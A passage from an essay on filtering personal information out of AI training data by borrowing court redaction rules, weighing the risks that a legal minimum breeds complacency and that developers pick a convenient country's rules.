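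### A minimum can become an excuse

A company could apply only the federal redaction rules and announce that its data meets "court standards". The data would still contain the home address and diagnosis from the fictional Ruth Okafor complaint.

Research on privacy suggests this worry is realistic. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine studies that used contextual integrity to evaluate language models. All nine replaced the privacy norms with something more convenient, such as statutes or people's stated preferences, and none took the theory's second step. Ganesh and colleagues read 31 papers on protecting users' prompts and found that more than half didn't discuss the limitations of their methods. If researchers stop at a convenient standard, a company with a release date will probably be tempted to do the same.

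Still, a fixed minimum is better than no filter, and outsiders can easily check it when the corpus is public, for example by searching for full birth dates. A promise to consider context is almost impossible to test.

Developers risk complacency mainly when they borrow only a rule's outcomes. Considering who might be in danger has no clear end point, unlike shortening account numbers. Developers should keep the minimum and publish a list of the sensitive details they knowingly leave in, next to the list of what they remove.

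### A developer can choose a convenient country

Developers can choose which legal system's rules to follow, and this undermines premise 2. The public process that produced a rule gives little legitimacy to a company that chose the rule because it wanted the result.

A developer that chooses among public rules is still more constrained than one that invents its own, provided that it takes a country's rules as a set. If it combined the American rule on litigants' names with the French rule on birth dates, it would keep both the names and the dates, which neither country normally allows and no public body has approved.

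Taking the stricter rule on each point also produces a set of rules that no country has adopted, but the developer then has to justify only the loss of useful text.

The factors leave less room for this kind of shopping, because American and Canadian judges both give weight to a person's youth and to highly personal matters such as sexual assault, even though they sometimes reach different results. A developer who borrows the factors can still decide how much each one counts, so it should set and publish the weights before it measures how much text each version of the filter would remove.
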